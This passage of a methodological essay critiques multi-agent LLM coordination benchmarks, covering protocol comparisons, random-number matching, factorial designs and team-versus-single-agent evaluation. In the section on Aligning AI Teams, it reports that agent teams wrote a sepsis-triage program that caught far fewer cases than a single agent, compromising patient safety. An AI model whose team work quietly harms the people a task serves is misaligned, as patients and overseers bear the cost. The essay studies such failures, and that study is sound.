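| Hierarchical | The Plant picks an Area, which picks a Cell | Accept | The problem goes back up to the Plant |
| Heterarchical | Cells bid in a mediated round | Bid, accept or reject | Mediation comes before any fallback |
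| Holonic | The Plant picks an Area, which picks a Cell | Accept or reject | The Area tries its other Cells, then the Plant steps in |

"Heterarchical" means that the agents have no fixed ranking, but DESBench's version keeps the three levels and a mediator, so the agents do not discuss freely as equals. "Holonic" describes units that manage themselves within limits while belonging to a larger unit.

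Wang and colleagues ran each protocol with two harnesses (LangGraph and AgentScope), three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5) and three scenarios with ten random seeds each. That makes 30 episodes for each combination of protocol, harness and model, or 720 in all. Each scenario fixes the layout, routes, arrival process, breakdown process, budgets and seeds. One scenario offers many possible routes. Another has a few fast Cells that agents are tempted to overload. In the third, some late-stage Cells are slow, so an early commitment can cause trouble much later.

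The table averages the results over the six combinations of harness and model. A truncated episode stopped early, for example because of a deadlock or lack of progress. Lateness is the total delay of the completed jobs, in simulated time.

| Protocol | Jobs completed, out of 10 | Episodes truncated | Decision steps | Messages | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 9.8 | 3% | 118 | 118 | 250 |
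| Hierarchical | 8.9 | 19% | 186 | 112 | 141 |
| Heterarchical | 9.5 | 9% | 242 | 319 | 148 |
| Holonic | 5.2 | 68% | 145 | 93 | 68 |

Centralised control finishes nearly all jobs with the fewest decisions, but the jobs are much later than under the hierarchical and heterarchical protocols. Bidding finishes almost as many jobs but takes nearly three times as many messages. Wang and colleagues point out that the holonic protocol's low lateness is misleading because the measure counts only finished jobs.

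They still say the holonic protocol stays within budget best, which they attribute to cautious local control. This seems too generous, because most of the apparent restraint comes from doing less work. In LangGraph, GPT-5.4 recorded 5.3 budget violations per episode under the holonic protocol and 57.2 under the hierarchical one, but it also completed only 2.8 jobs instead of 9.2. Gemini completed similar numbers of jobs under the two protocols (9.0 and 9.7), and its violations were also similar (51.0 and 54.7).

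### Identical dynamics but different decisions

Wang and colleagues write that their design isolates coordination as "the sole experimental variable". This is true of the simulator, because if two arms reach the same state and take the same joint action, the same rules determine what happens next.

Agents under different protocols don't face an identical decision problem, which would require them to choose at the same moments, from the same options and with the same information. A Cell can reject work under the holonic protocol but not under the hierarchical one. A Cell that bids also gets information about the bidding round, which doesn't exist under the other protocols. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both changes.

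The number of model calls changes too. With GPT-5.4 in LangGraph, an average episode took 118 decision steps under centralised control and 331 under the heterarchical protocol. Some of the extra steps come from the levels of decision-making that a hierarchy adds. In a smaller factory with three Areas and nine Cells, ten jobs with three stages each make 30 operations. The models made 90 decisions under centralised control (three per operation) and 150 under the hierarchical protocol (five per operation).

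These changes don't make the comparison unfair, because they are what a protocol is. Two protocols that gave every agent the same decision problem would be the same protocol. On the bridge, two carriers without names that move simultaneously can average at most 1.25. If one chooses after seeing the other's choice, they can score 2 every time by both following the rule "wait if the other has just chosen Go, and otherwise go." The whole gain of 0.75 comes from giving the second carrier more information, so an evaluator who withheld that information to make the arms equal would remove the protocol being tested.

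The reply is correct but limited. DESBench measures the effect of replacing one whole protocol with another, which is what a factory owner choosing between them would want to know. But it can't identify which part of the protocol caused the difference. The heterarchical protocol completes about 0.7 more jobs than the hierarchical one, which could be because Cells can refuse bad assignments, because bids carry useful information, or because the models make 30 per cent more decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that too much communication confuses the system, or that local autonomy fragments it. They may be correct, but these comparisons don't test either explanation. DPBench is better suited to such questions because it can vary the rounds of messages alone.

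A difference between arms belongs to the protocol only if it follows from the rules about turns, information, authority or conflicts. A clearer prompt, a longer time limit or a better fallback rule in one arm does not follow from those rules. An evaluator should keep these the same across arms, or list them as differences if that is impossible.

### Are differences between models secondary?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the protocol is the dominant source of variation and that differences between models and harnesses are usually secondary. The number of completed jobs, averaged over the two harnesses, supports this only in part:

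| Protocol | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Hierarchical | 9.1 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Heterarchical | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Holonic | 3.1 | 9.0 | 3.5 |

Under the holonic protocol, Gemini completes almost three times as many jobs as GPT-5.4, but Gemini's own best and worst protocols are only one job apart. The protocol accounts for 63 per cent of the variance in these twelve averages, the model for 16 per cent, and differences in how models respond to particular protocols for the remaining 21 per cent. The protocol's share is the largest almost entirely because two models do badly under the holonic protocol. Without the holonic row, the protocol accounts for 37 per cent and the model for 39 per cent.

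The lateness results support the claim better. Every combination of model and harness had a lateness of about 250 under centralised control and between 123 and 157 under the hierarchical and heterarchical protocols.

In the smaller factory, with Gemini in LangGraph, the holonic and hierarchical arms had the same average on all 15 main measures, down to the last published digit. This is probably because Gemini's Cells never used their right to reject work, which made the two protocols equivalent in practice. In the same factory, GPT-5.4 exchanged 137 messages per episode under the holonic protocol, compared with 90 under the hierarchical one, and failed to finish about a third of its jobs. That would fit if its Cells kept rejecting work. It would therefore be more accurate to conclude that GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 misuse the freedom to reject work than that bounded autonomy fails in general.

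Gemini's results also show that two harnesses aren't always two separate tests. In the main experiment, its holonic averages were identical in LangGraph and AgentScope on all 15 measures. Both harnesses are thin layers that pass on the same information, so with deterministic output the second can produce the same results as the first.

### Why sharing a seed is not enough

Even under the same rules, one arm can have better luck, because a simulator uses random numbers for events such as arrivals, breakdowns and repair times. Evaluators usually try to match these numbers by starting both arms with the same seed, the number that fixes a generator's whole sequence. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* why this often fails. A standard generator produces numbers in order, so the hundredth number is the same in both arms, but it may set a repair time in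 one arm and an arrival in the other.

Suppose the heterarchical arm draws one extra random number to break a tie between equal bids. Every later draw then shifts by one place. The number that set the repair time of machine 3 in the hierarchical arm now sets something else, and the two factories face different random events from then on.

Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a simulated epidemic with a placebo vaccine. The vaccine never works, but the program still draws a random number for each recipient to check whether it did. These extra draws change who infects whom afterwards, so the placebo appears to have effects.

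A common precaution is to use a separate random number generator for each kind of event, such as arrivals or breakdowns. An extra tie-break then can't change the breakdowns. But if one arm has an extra breakdown, the random numbers for all later breakdowns in that arm still won't match those in the other arm.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a name for the event:

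*U*ₑ = *g*(seed, name of event *e*).

An event could be named "machine 3, second breakdown, repair time". If it occurs in both arms, it gets the same random number in each, whatever happened before. This property is called execution invariance.

Matching makes a comparison more precise. If *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the scores in two arms, and the evaluator runs *M* matched pairs of episodes, the variance of the average difference is

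(1/*M*) × [Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀)].

Suppose the number of completed jobs per episode has a variance of 4 in each arm. Without matching, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference between arms is 8. If matching produces a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 3.2 and the variance of the difference falls to 1.6, so the evaluator needs only a fifth as many episodes for the same precision. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports a more than tenfold reduction in the runs needed for some health simulations. The reduction will probably be smaller when language models have randomness of their own, since matching the simulator's random numbers doesn't remove it.

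Random events that differ between arms make an average over many independent seeds noisier but don't bias it. They also make comparisons between individual pairs of episodes unreliable. If the hierarchical arm finishes a job that the holonic arm doesn't, the reason may be the protocol or an unrelated breakdown.

DESBench lists the state of its random generator as part of the simulator's internal state, which suggests that it draws numbers in order and could have this problem. Gemini's identical results don't rule it out, because arms that make the same decisions also use the same number of draws. A better check is a placebo arm, such as the same protocol with one extra random draw that nothing uses. If the results change, the events are not properly matched. The placebo may not trigger every mismatch, though, so unchanged results don't prove that the events match.

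### What to match when the agents' choices affect events

Some events, such as job arrivals, don't depend on the agents, so an evaluator can write their schedule before the episode and use it in every arm. Breakdowns are more difficult because they may depend on how hard the agents work the machines, as in DESBench's late-commitment scenario. In that case, imposing the same breakdowns on every arm would hide the damage done by a protocol that overloads machines.

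The evaluator should instead match the random number *U*ₑ across arms and let the probability of a breakdown vary with the state. A breakdown happens if *U*ₑ < *p*ₑ(*s*), where *p*ₑ(*s*) is its probability in state *s*. Suppose the probability is 10 per cent for a lightly loaded machine and 30 per cent for a heavily loaded one. If *U*ₑ is 0.05, the machine breaks down in both arms, and if it is 0.6, the machine breaks down in neither. If it is 0.2, the machine breaks down only in an arm that has loaded it heavily, so that breakdown is an effect of the protocol.

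Once decisions differ between two arms, some events in one will have no counterpart in the other. For example, a job that never leaves the Plant in the holonic arm has no repair delay to compare with the other arm's. The different history is part of what the protocol caused, so it doesn't mean the matching failed. But the two factories may have different problems at minute 40, so comparing them minute by minute no longer makes much sense, and the evaluator should compare the results of whole episodes instead.

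To study one decision more closely, the evaluator can save the state just before it and run each protocol from a copy. The saved states should come from episodes run under every protocol. If they all came from centralised episodes, the test would cover only the situations that centralised control tends to create, and might leave out the jams that a bidding system has to deal with. The evaluator also needs to handle outstanding commitments carefully, because a half-finished round of bidding may have no meaning under another protocol.

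All this is easier if the code separates the simulator from the protocol and the simulator accepts only a list of actions. The evaluator can then record the actions from an episode and replay them with the protocol switched off. If the replay reaches a different final state, the protocol code must be changing the environment by some means other than those actions. The turn-taking bridge from the start of this section would fail this test.

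The log should contain enough detail to explain each change of state. DESBench records which agent had to act, when, whether the cause was a factory event or a protocol object such as a rejection, and whether the model or the fallback rule made the choice. An evaluator who also logs the arm, the seed, the event's name and the state before and after can find where two matched episodes first differ. The protocol is a plausible cause if that difference is a Cell's rejection, but there is a bug if it is the arrival of a job.

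### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

The factory agents all work for one owner. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people who want different things from one shared resource. It compares a coordinator, one agent acting for all the users, with a team in which each user has their own agent. Agents can message each other in a peer-to-peer team but not in a silent team.

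There are 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers share a budget of model tokens for overnight jobs, programmers share the machines that test code before a release, patients share a clinic's calendar, and friends share a food order or a booking. The table gives the results for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the three settings with the clearest group scores:

| Setting | What the score measures | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Peer-to-peer team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
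|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honours it about twice as often as the team does. Silent teams did far worse with the token budget, at 7 and 2 per cent. In the clinic, where agents can also read shared patient notes, the silent teams matched or beat the peer-to-peer teams for four of five models.

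In Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget scenarios, every arm has the same jobs, budget, per-minute token limit, written policy and job-management tools. The messaging tools vary between arms. In one example, four users want 288 million tokens but have 100 million between them. Two of the settings also have a "solo" arm, in which one user owns all the work. The solo and coordinator arms both use a single agent, so comparing them shows whether it matters that the work belongs to several people.

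But the agents don't start with the same request. The coordinator gets one message that describes everyone's jobs and ends with "Do your best for everyone." In the team, Nadia's agent is told only that her 40 jobs are evidence for an important launch review. Nobody asks it to care about the other three users, and it has to find out from them that one job could easily wait until Friday. The gap between coordinator and team may therefore reflect differences in the number of agents, what each agent knows at the start and what each is trying to achieve. The team's setup is realistic, because people ask their own agents for what they want, but it means that a low group score doesn't necessarily come from an inability to coordinate. An extra arm could give every team agent the coordinator's full message, which would separate the effect of different goals and knowledge from the effect of having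 several agents.

Instructions matter a great deal in these settings. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own, and every version of the lead improved the team's score. A lead also told to rank jobs strictly by value did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But all the leads were told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, and the coordinator wasn't. Stricter booking instructions also raised the Opus 5 team's score in the clinic from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84, but the coordinator didn't get those instructions. These results show that the teams can improve, but showing that a team with a lead is the better organisation would require giving the coordinator the same instructions.

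The clocks also differ. In the token-budget setting, agents act one at a time, and when one chooses to wait for up to an hour, the clock moves forward for all of them. The share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in Sonnet 5 teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think nobody in the larger teams took responsibility, and the success of the leads supports this. But having more agents in the queue also makes it more likely that one agent's wait will use up the night before the others have had a turn. Giving each agent its own waiting time, so that the clock moves only when everyone is waiting, would test how much this matters.

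The shared orders and bookings run in real time, so a slow model has less time to read its messages. The agent that placed the final order was sent the user's request in 94 to 99 per cent of completed team episodes, but it could see the request when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran a sample of failed Opus 5 episodes, 46 per cent succeeded with no changes, and 73 per cent succeeded with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Part of the team's disadvantage therefore came from when messages arrived, which depends on the software as much as on the agents.

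Arms that start with the same scenarios can also end up with different ones when episodes are excluded. Paliskara and colleagues excluded episodes in which the model's provider returned repeated errors, mostly because of rate limits or overload. For Sonnet 5 in groups of four, this left 153 of 200 episodes for the ordinary team, but only 79 of 200 for the team whose lead alone could change jobs and had to rank them by value. If busy episodes are more likely to cause errors, the remaining ones may be unusually easy. In the clinic, they compared silent and peer-to-peer teams only on episodes that both had run, and doing the same here would make the comparison with the lead more reliable.

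## Changing one part of the protocol at a time

DESBench compares whole protocols, which can show that one works better than another but not which rules made the difference. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of star, chain and tree arrangements has the same limitation, because a star removes most direct routes between agents and may also put the agent in the middle in charge.

To find the cause of a result, an evaluator has to test the parts of the protocol separately. The main parts are timing (whether agents act at once or in turn), message rounds (how often they can talk before acting), message routes (who can reach whom, and how), the instructions in the prompt, and group size. DPBench varies all of these except the routes, and its results show how easily changing one part changes something else too.

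### How DPBench works

*N* philosophers sit around a table with *N* forks. At each step, a philosopher can grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats for one step. The forks then go back on the table automatically, and the philosopher is hungry again. If two philosophers reach for the same fork at once, the one with the lower number gets it. Each philosopher sees only its own state and whether its two forks are free.

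The simulator declares a deadlock and stops the episode when every philosopher is hungry and holds exactly one fork. Otherwise the episode lasts 30 steps. Hasan and BusiReddyGari report the share of episodes that deadlock and how many meals the whole group eats per step.

This deadlock test is stricter than it sounds, because it counts a group as a failure even if the philosophers would have released their forks at the next step.

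Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five models from 2025. They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 for 20 episodes per condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and a random baseline for 30. The most detailed tests use Gemini and start with five philosophers who act at the same time and cannot talk. Each row of the table makes one change to that setup.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per step |
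|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0.15 |
| Philosophers act in turn | 30 | 0% | 0–11% | 0.06 |
| One message round | 30 | 87% | 70–95% | 0.14 |
| Three message rounds | 20 | 0% | 0–16% | 0.56 |
| Five message rounds | 20 | 5% | 1–24% | 0.53 |
| Memory of three steps | 20 | 85% | 64–95% | 0.15 |
| Memory of five steps | 20 | 90% | 70–97% | 0.27 |
| Goals removed from the prompt | 20 | 100% | 84–100% | 0.00 |
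| Prompt advises predicting neighbours | 20 | 5% | 1–24% | 0.59 |
| Prompt advises waiting sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0–16% | 0.28 |
| Prompt gives an ordering rule | 20 | 0% | 0–16% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers | 30 | 10% | 4–26% | 1.11 |

The large differences are clearly not chance. Memory has no visible effect on deadlock, though 20 episodes could easily miss a moderate one.

### Acting in turn

Taking turns eliminates deadlock for Gemini, but the results for other models are mixed. The table also lists meals per round, with each philosopher acting once per round.

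| Agents | Deadlock, at once | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per round, at once | Meals per round, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Random | 13% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.24 |

DPBench reports meals per step, but all five philosophers move in a step when they act at once, and only one moves when they take turns. Per step, GPT-5.2 averages almost four times as many meals when the philosophers act at once (0.446 against 0.115), but per round it averages more when they take turns.

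The same difference affects the deadlock rate. Thirty steps give each of five philosophers 30 moves in the simultaneous mode but only six in the sequential one, so a group that takes turns has much less time to get stuck. GPT-5.2's simultaneous deadlocks came at step 12 on average, when each philosopher had had twice as many moves as a sequential episode allows. This could explain some of Gemini's fall from 90 per cent to zero, though probably not all of it. Hasan and BusiReddyGari published the full log of every episode, so anyone can check by counting only the simultaneous deadlocks in the first six steps.

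Turn-taking in DPBench also combines two changes that the bridge example kept separate. Each philosopher sees what the earlier ones did, and the simulator carries out each move before the next philosopher chooses, so two philosophers can never reach for the same fork at once. In a third arm, the philosophers could choose in turn, seeing earlier choices, while the simulator waits to carry out all the moves simultaneously. That would show how much of the benefit comes from information alone.

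### Message rounds and dummy channels

One message round barely helps Gemini, while three rounds bring deadlock down to zero. The two conditions differ in more than the number of rounds, so this result doesn't show that the agents need several exchanges to reach agreement.

With one round, each philosopher sends its message together with its move, so its neighbours read the message before the next step, after the move it announces has happened. With three rounds, all the discussion takes place before anyone moves. The discussion prompt also asks each philosopher what it intends to do and what it would like its neighbours to do, which the one-round prompt does not. The experiment lacks an arm with a single round of discussion before the move. If that arm also prevented deadlock, the cause would be the timing of the messages or what the prompt asks for, rather than the number of messages.

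Late messages can even make deadlock more common. With one round of messages, the deadlock rate rose from 25 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 77 to 93 per cent for Llama. GPT-5.2's philosophers followed through on their messages only 29 per cent of the time, so a neighbour who believed them would often have been wrong.

Extra rounds also mean longer prompts and more model calls, which might help even if the messages were useless. An evaluator can test this with a dummy channel. The agents write messages at the usual times, but the harness replaces each one with irrelevant text of the same length, such as a weather report, before delivering it. The real and dummy arms then have the same number of calls and the same amount of text, and differ only in content.

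Suppose, with invented numbers, that the philosophers' deadlock rate is 90 per cent with no channel, 60 per cent with a dummy channel and zero with a real one. The content of the messages then accounts for 60 points of the improvement, and the other 30 come from things like extra calls and longer prompts. If the dummy channel alone cut deadlock to 5 per cent, the content would account for only 5 points.

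The choice of dummy text can affect the results, especially when the agents are copies of one model. If each philosopher gets a different weather report, their prompts differ, which may be enough to make them reach for different forks. A careful evaluator would therefore run two dummy arms, one that sends everyone the same text and one that sends different texts. Real messages from another episode would look more natural, but they would contain false promises, which could do damage that a weather report wouldn't. Irrelevant text can also distract the agents, which would make the real channel look better than it is. The arm with no channel helps to reveal this, because distracted agents may do worse than agents with no channel.

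### Instructions that contain the answer

Under the ordering rule, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones take their left fork first. Some neighbours then reach first for the same fork, and whoever doesn't get it must wait empty-handed. The philosophers can never all hold one fork each, so deadlock is impossible if everyone follows the rule.

Gemini's philosophers evidently followed the rule. They ate 22 meals in each of the 20 episodes, or 0.733 meals per step. This shows that the rule works and that the model can follow it. It is not evidence that the agents can work out how to share forks, because the prompt already contained the rule for doing so.

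Models do seem able to devise such a rule. In one of the tasks that Xia and colleagues use to test TraceFix, their method for repairing coordination protocols, a language model wrote the protocol for all seven philosophers and produced a correct ordering on its first attempt. Avoiding deadlock is harder when each agent has to choose for itself. In one DPBench transcript, three GPT-5.2 philosophers each decided to follow a "consistent order" and took their right fork first, which helped cause a deadlock. Ordering the forks helps, but taking the right fork first fails if every philosopher does it.

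Three arms would separate these abilities. In the first, no agent gets a rule. In the second, one agent writes a rule and sends it to the others. In the third, the evaluator supplies a rule that works. The gap between the first two shows the value of having one agent write the group's plan, and the gap between the last two shows how good that agent's rule is.

The other prompts contain part of the answer too. The one about predicting neighbours also suggests waiting if everyone is likely to grab at the same time, so we can't credit its success to prediction alone. The prompt that only suggests waiting sometimes reduces deadlock to zero, but the philosophers eat only half as much.

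### Group size

As noted in the first section, moving to ten philosophers reduces deadlock even for random agents, which went from four deadlocks in 30 episodes (13 per cent) to none in 30. These counts are too small to be strong evidence by themselves, but we should expect fewer deadlocks with more philosophers anyway, because a deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of doing so at some moment, the chance that all of them did would be 33 per cent with five philosophers (0.8⁵) and 11 per cent with ten (0.8¹⁰).

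Random agents had only 13 points to lose, so subtracting their 13-point fall from Gemini's 80-point fall doesn't isolate the part due to coordination. Meal counts are a little more informative. Random philosophers ate about 0.06 meals each per step at both tables, so the larger table doesn't offer more food per head. Gemini's philosophers ate 0.03 at the smaller table and 0.11 at the larger one. This suggests that the larger group also changed how the model's choices fitted together, although much of the increase may reflect the absence of deadlocks.

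GPT-5.2's deadlock rate was 95 per cent with three philosophers and 25 per cent with five. Such results don't show that larger teams coordinate better.

### What later models do

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) is a follow-up with newer models. With five philosophers and 30 episodes per model, the deadlock rate was 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53 per cent for GPT-5.4.

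These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The philosophers now take turns in an order that is reshuffled each round, an episode lasts only five rounds, and eating is a separate action that uses up a turn. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2, which never deadlocked when five philosophers took turns under the old rules. The follow-up does show that deadlock was still common for some models released in 2026, and that taking turns doesn't always prevent it.

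The follow-up also shows why deadlock rates need to be read together with meal counts. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 per cent of episodes, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, but its philosophers never ate.

### When two changes interact

Most of the Gemini tests change one thing from a single baseline, so they show the effect of each change only at that baseline. The effect may be different once something else has changed. In a factorial design, the evaluator runs every combination of the factors' settings. The simplest design has two factors with two settings each. This table uses invented numbers for the percentage of jobs that a team finishes.

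| | No leader | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 40 | 45 |
| **Messages** | 50 | 80 |

Starting from the top left, a leader adds 5 points and messages add 10. Someone who tested only these two changes would expect both together to add 15 and might decide that neither was worth the trouble. In fact they add 40, because a leader that cannot send instructions is not much use. The interaction is the part that the separate effects don't predict:

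80 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 25.

The result is different if we start from the bottom right of the table and remove one part at a time. Removing the leader lowers the score by 30 points and removing the messages lowers it by 35. Together that is 65, more than the whole gain of 40, so there is no single answer to how much of the gain is due to the leader. Averaged over the two message settings, the leader adds (5 + 30)/2 = 17.5 points, and by the same method messages add 22.5. These averages add up to 40, but no team in the table gains 17.5 points from having a leader.

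A factorial design estimates average effects efficiently because every episode counts towards both factors. With *n* independent episodes in each cell and variance σ² per episode, the estimate of an average effect has variance σ²/*n*, but the estimate of the interaction has variance 4σ²/*n*. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many episodes as detecting an average effect of the same size.

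DPBench includes one full factorial experiment, for GPT-5.2, with two kinds of timing, two group sizes, and messages on or off. Each combination has 20 episodes.

| Timing and group size | Deadlock, no messages | Deadlock, one message round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, five | 25% | 65% | +40 |
| At once, three | 95% | 100% | +5 |
| In turn, five | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| In turn, three | 0% | 10% | +10 |

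On average, messages raise deadlock by 14 points, but almost three-quarters of this comes from the first row. The second row is not very informative, because a group that already deadlocks 95 per cent of the time can hardly get worse. An evaluator looking for interactions should choose a task on which no arm is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

### Message routes in Silo-Bench

*Silo-Bench* uses a factorial design on a much larger scale. It splits the data for a problem equally among the agents, and every agent must submit the complete answer. Its 30 tasks are in three groups of ten. In the easiest group, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number. In the second, agents mainly need data from their neighbours in a chain. In the hardest group, which includes sorting, any agent may need data from any other.

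The agents communicate by direct messages, broadcasts to everyone, or a shared file system. Anything an agent sends or writes in one round becomes visible in the next, so all three routes have the same timing, unlike DPBench's message conditions. With six team sizes and three models, there are 30 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 1,620 combinations, each run once. The table shows the average percentage of agents that submitted the right answer.

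| Route | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 38.9 | 20.3 | 10.5 |
| Broadcast | 40.4 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| Shared files | 31.5 | 16.0 | 9.5 |

Broadcasting is the best route for DeepSeek and the worst for the other two models, so testing only one model would have led to misleading advice about routes. Shared files are less successful than broadcasting only for DeepSeek, although *Silo-Bench* describes them as consistently less successful. Each average covers 180 runs, which is enough to suggest a pattern. But each combination of task, route, size and model was run only once, so a surprising result for one combination could easily be luck.

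The main conclusion of *Silo-Bench* is that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. They often find a sensible communication pattern without being told. For example, when 20 DeepSeek agents had to find the largest number, nearly all sent their data to Agent 0. But on the easiest group of tasks, DeepSeek's average partial-credit score was 88 per cent, while only 62 per cent of agents got the answer exactly right.

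The evidence for where the failure happens is more mixed than this conclusion implies. The researchers classified a sample of runs, allowing each run to be in more than one category. In 37 per cent of them, agents submitted an answer before gathering enough information. One agent submitted after hearing from 28 of 100 agents. In 30 per cent, the agents submitted different answers. Only 29 per cent had the failure that best fits the conclusion, where an agent received all the data and still got the answer wrong. Submitting too early is a failure of judgement, but it also means that the agent failed to collect the information.

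The partial scores on the hardest tasks also need a chance baseline. With 50 or more agents, no agent got these tasks right, but partial scores were 8 to 16 per cent. *Silo-Bench* takes these scores as a sign that agents had acquired some of the global information. Partial credit depends on the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence, and even a random ordering of 200 numbers has an increasing subsequence about 24 numbers long, or 12 per cent.

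In *Silo-Bench*, adding agents again changes the task, because each agent's share of the data stays the same and the total grows. *Silo-Bench* handles this better than DPBench does, by also giving a lone agent all the data for each team size. On the easiest tasks, the success rate of GPT-OSS teams fell from 82 per cent with two agents to 10 per cent with 100, while that of a lone agent with the same data fell from 97 to 20 per cent. Much of the teams' decline therefore comes from having more data to process. In relative terms, the team's success rate was 15 per cent lower than the lone agent's with two agents and 50 per cent lower with 100. On the hardest tasks, it was 49 per cent lower with two agents and 100 per cent lower with 50.

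*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, studies only sorting. Each agent sees one segment of a list, and the communication routes tested are direct messages, broadcasts and a shared store of named values. Success again drops sharply as the team grows. The agents fail to keep the shared state consistent, agree on conventions and stop at the right time. A package of fixes called CAMOC helps with every route tested, but it helps most with the shared store, so its effect depends on the route. CAMOC combines better information sharing, an early exchange of facts about the whole list, and a check before a single final submission. An evaluator would have to test these separately to learn which are needed with the shared store.

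Routes can also differ in which agents they connect. *AgentsNet* (2025) varies the shape and size of the network across five problems from distributed computing.

### Who is responsible for the whole

Evaluators can also vary the authority part of a protocol. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that would make a team behave as safely as a single agent with the same model. In one task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program can do both on the data provided. The safety score is the share of cases the program catches.

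The baseline team has a project manager and eight coders who share a workspace. The manager splits the program into eight parts and gives one to each coder. The agents can't message each other directly. This team caught fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap with a group chat, which helped some models but not others. They also tested code review with dedicated reviewers, with coders reviewing each other, and with the manager reviewing everything. They ran each setup with an ordinary prompt and with a safety-focused one, and none of the six combinations reliably closed the gap.

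The most helpful changes were appointing one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix problems in any module did not work reliably. Comparing the safety lead with this shared responsibility comes close to changing one factor, because the duty is much the same and only the number of agents who hold it differs. Srinivasan and colleagues also ran a single agent with extra safety wording, to check that the improved teams weren't benefiting just from being told to care about safety.

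The lead and the specification form a two-by-two design. The table shows the percentage-point gain in safety score over the baseline team, averaged over five models with roughly 30 runs per cell. The second task is to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
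| Sum of the separate gains | 41.6 | 6.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, making both changes together gains about 10 points less than the sum of their separate gains. Their effects may partly overlap, but the ceiling on scores could also explain the shortfall, since 31 per cent of the sepsis runs reached it. For Mythos Preview, the separate gains were 79 and 54 points, which sum to 133 on a 100-point scale. On the recommender, where almost no run reached the ceiling, the combined gain is slightly larger than the sum.

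To find out how each change worked, Srinivasan and colleagues also had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. After they controlled for these three behaviours, the gain from having a lead on the sepsis task shrank from 26 to 6 points, while the gain from the specification hardly changed. They infer that the lead gets the team to check and repair the whole program, and that the specification makes each coder more cautious. The same behaviours explained 84 per cent of the gap between a team and a single agent on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the recommender.

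Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the protocols at random but not the behaviours, so this analysis doesn't prove that testing caused the improvement. Runs in which somebody tested the program may have been better in other ways. To settle this, a further arm could have the harness test the complete program automatically and show every coder the results, without appointing a lead. If that team did as well as one with a lead, the test results would matter more than having someone in charge.

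## Matching information and computation between arms

Arms usually differ most in information and computation when one is a single agent and the other is a team. A team tends to make more model calls, write more text, see more of the environment and get more attempts. Each of these can raise the team's score even if its members coordinate badly or not at all.

Suppose one agent solves a task 40 per cent of the time. If three copies never communicate and their successes are independent, the probability that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. If the benchmark accepts any correct solution, this team scores nearly twice as much as the single agent, but one agent with three attempts would score the same as the team.

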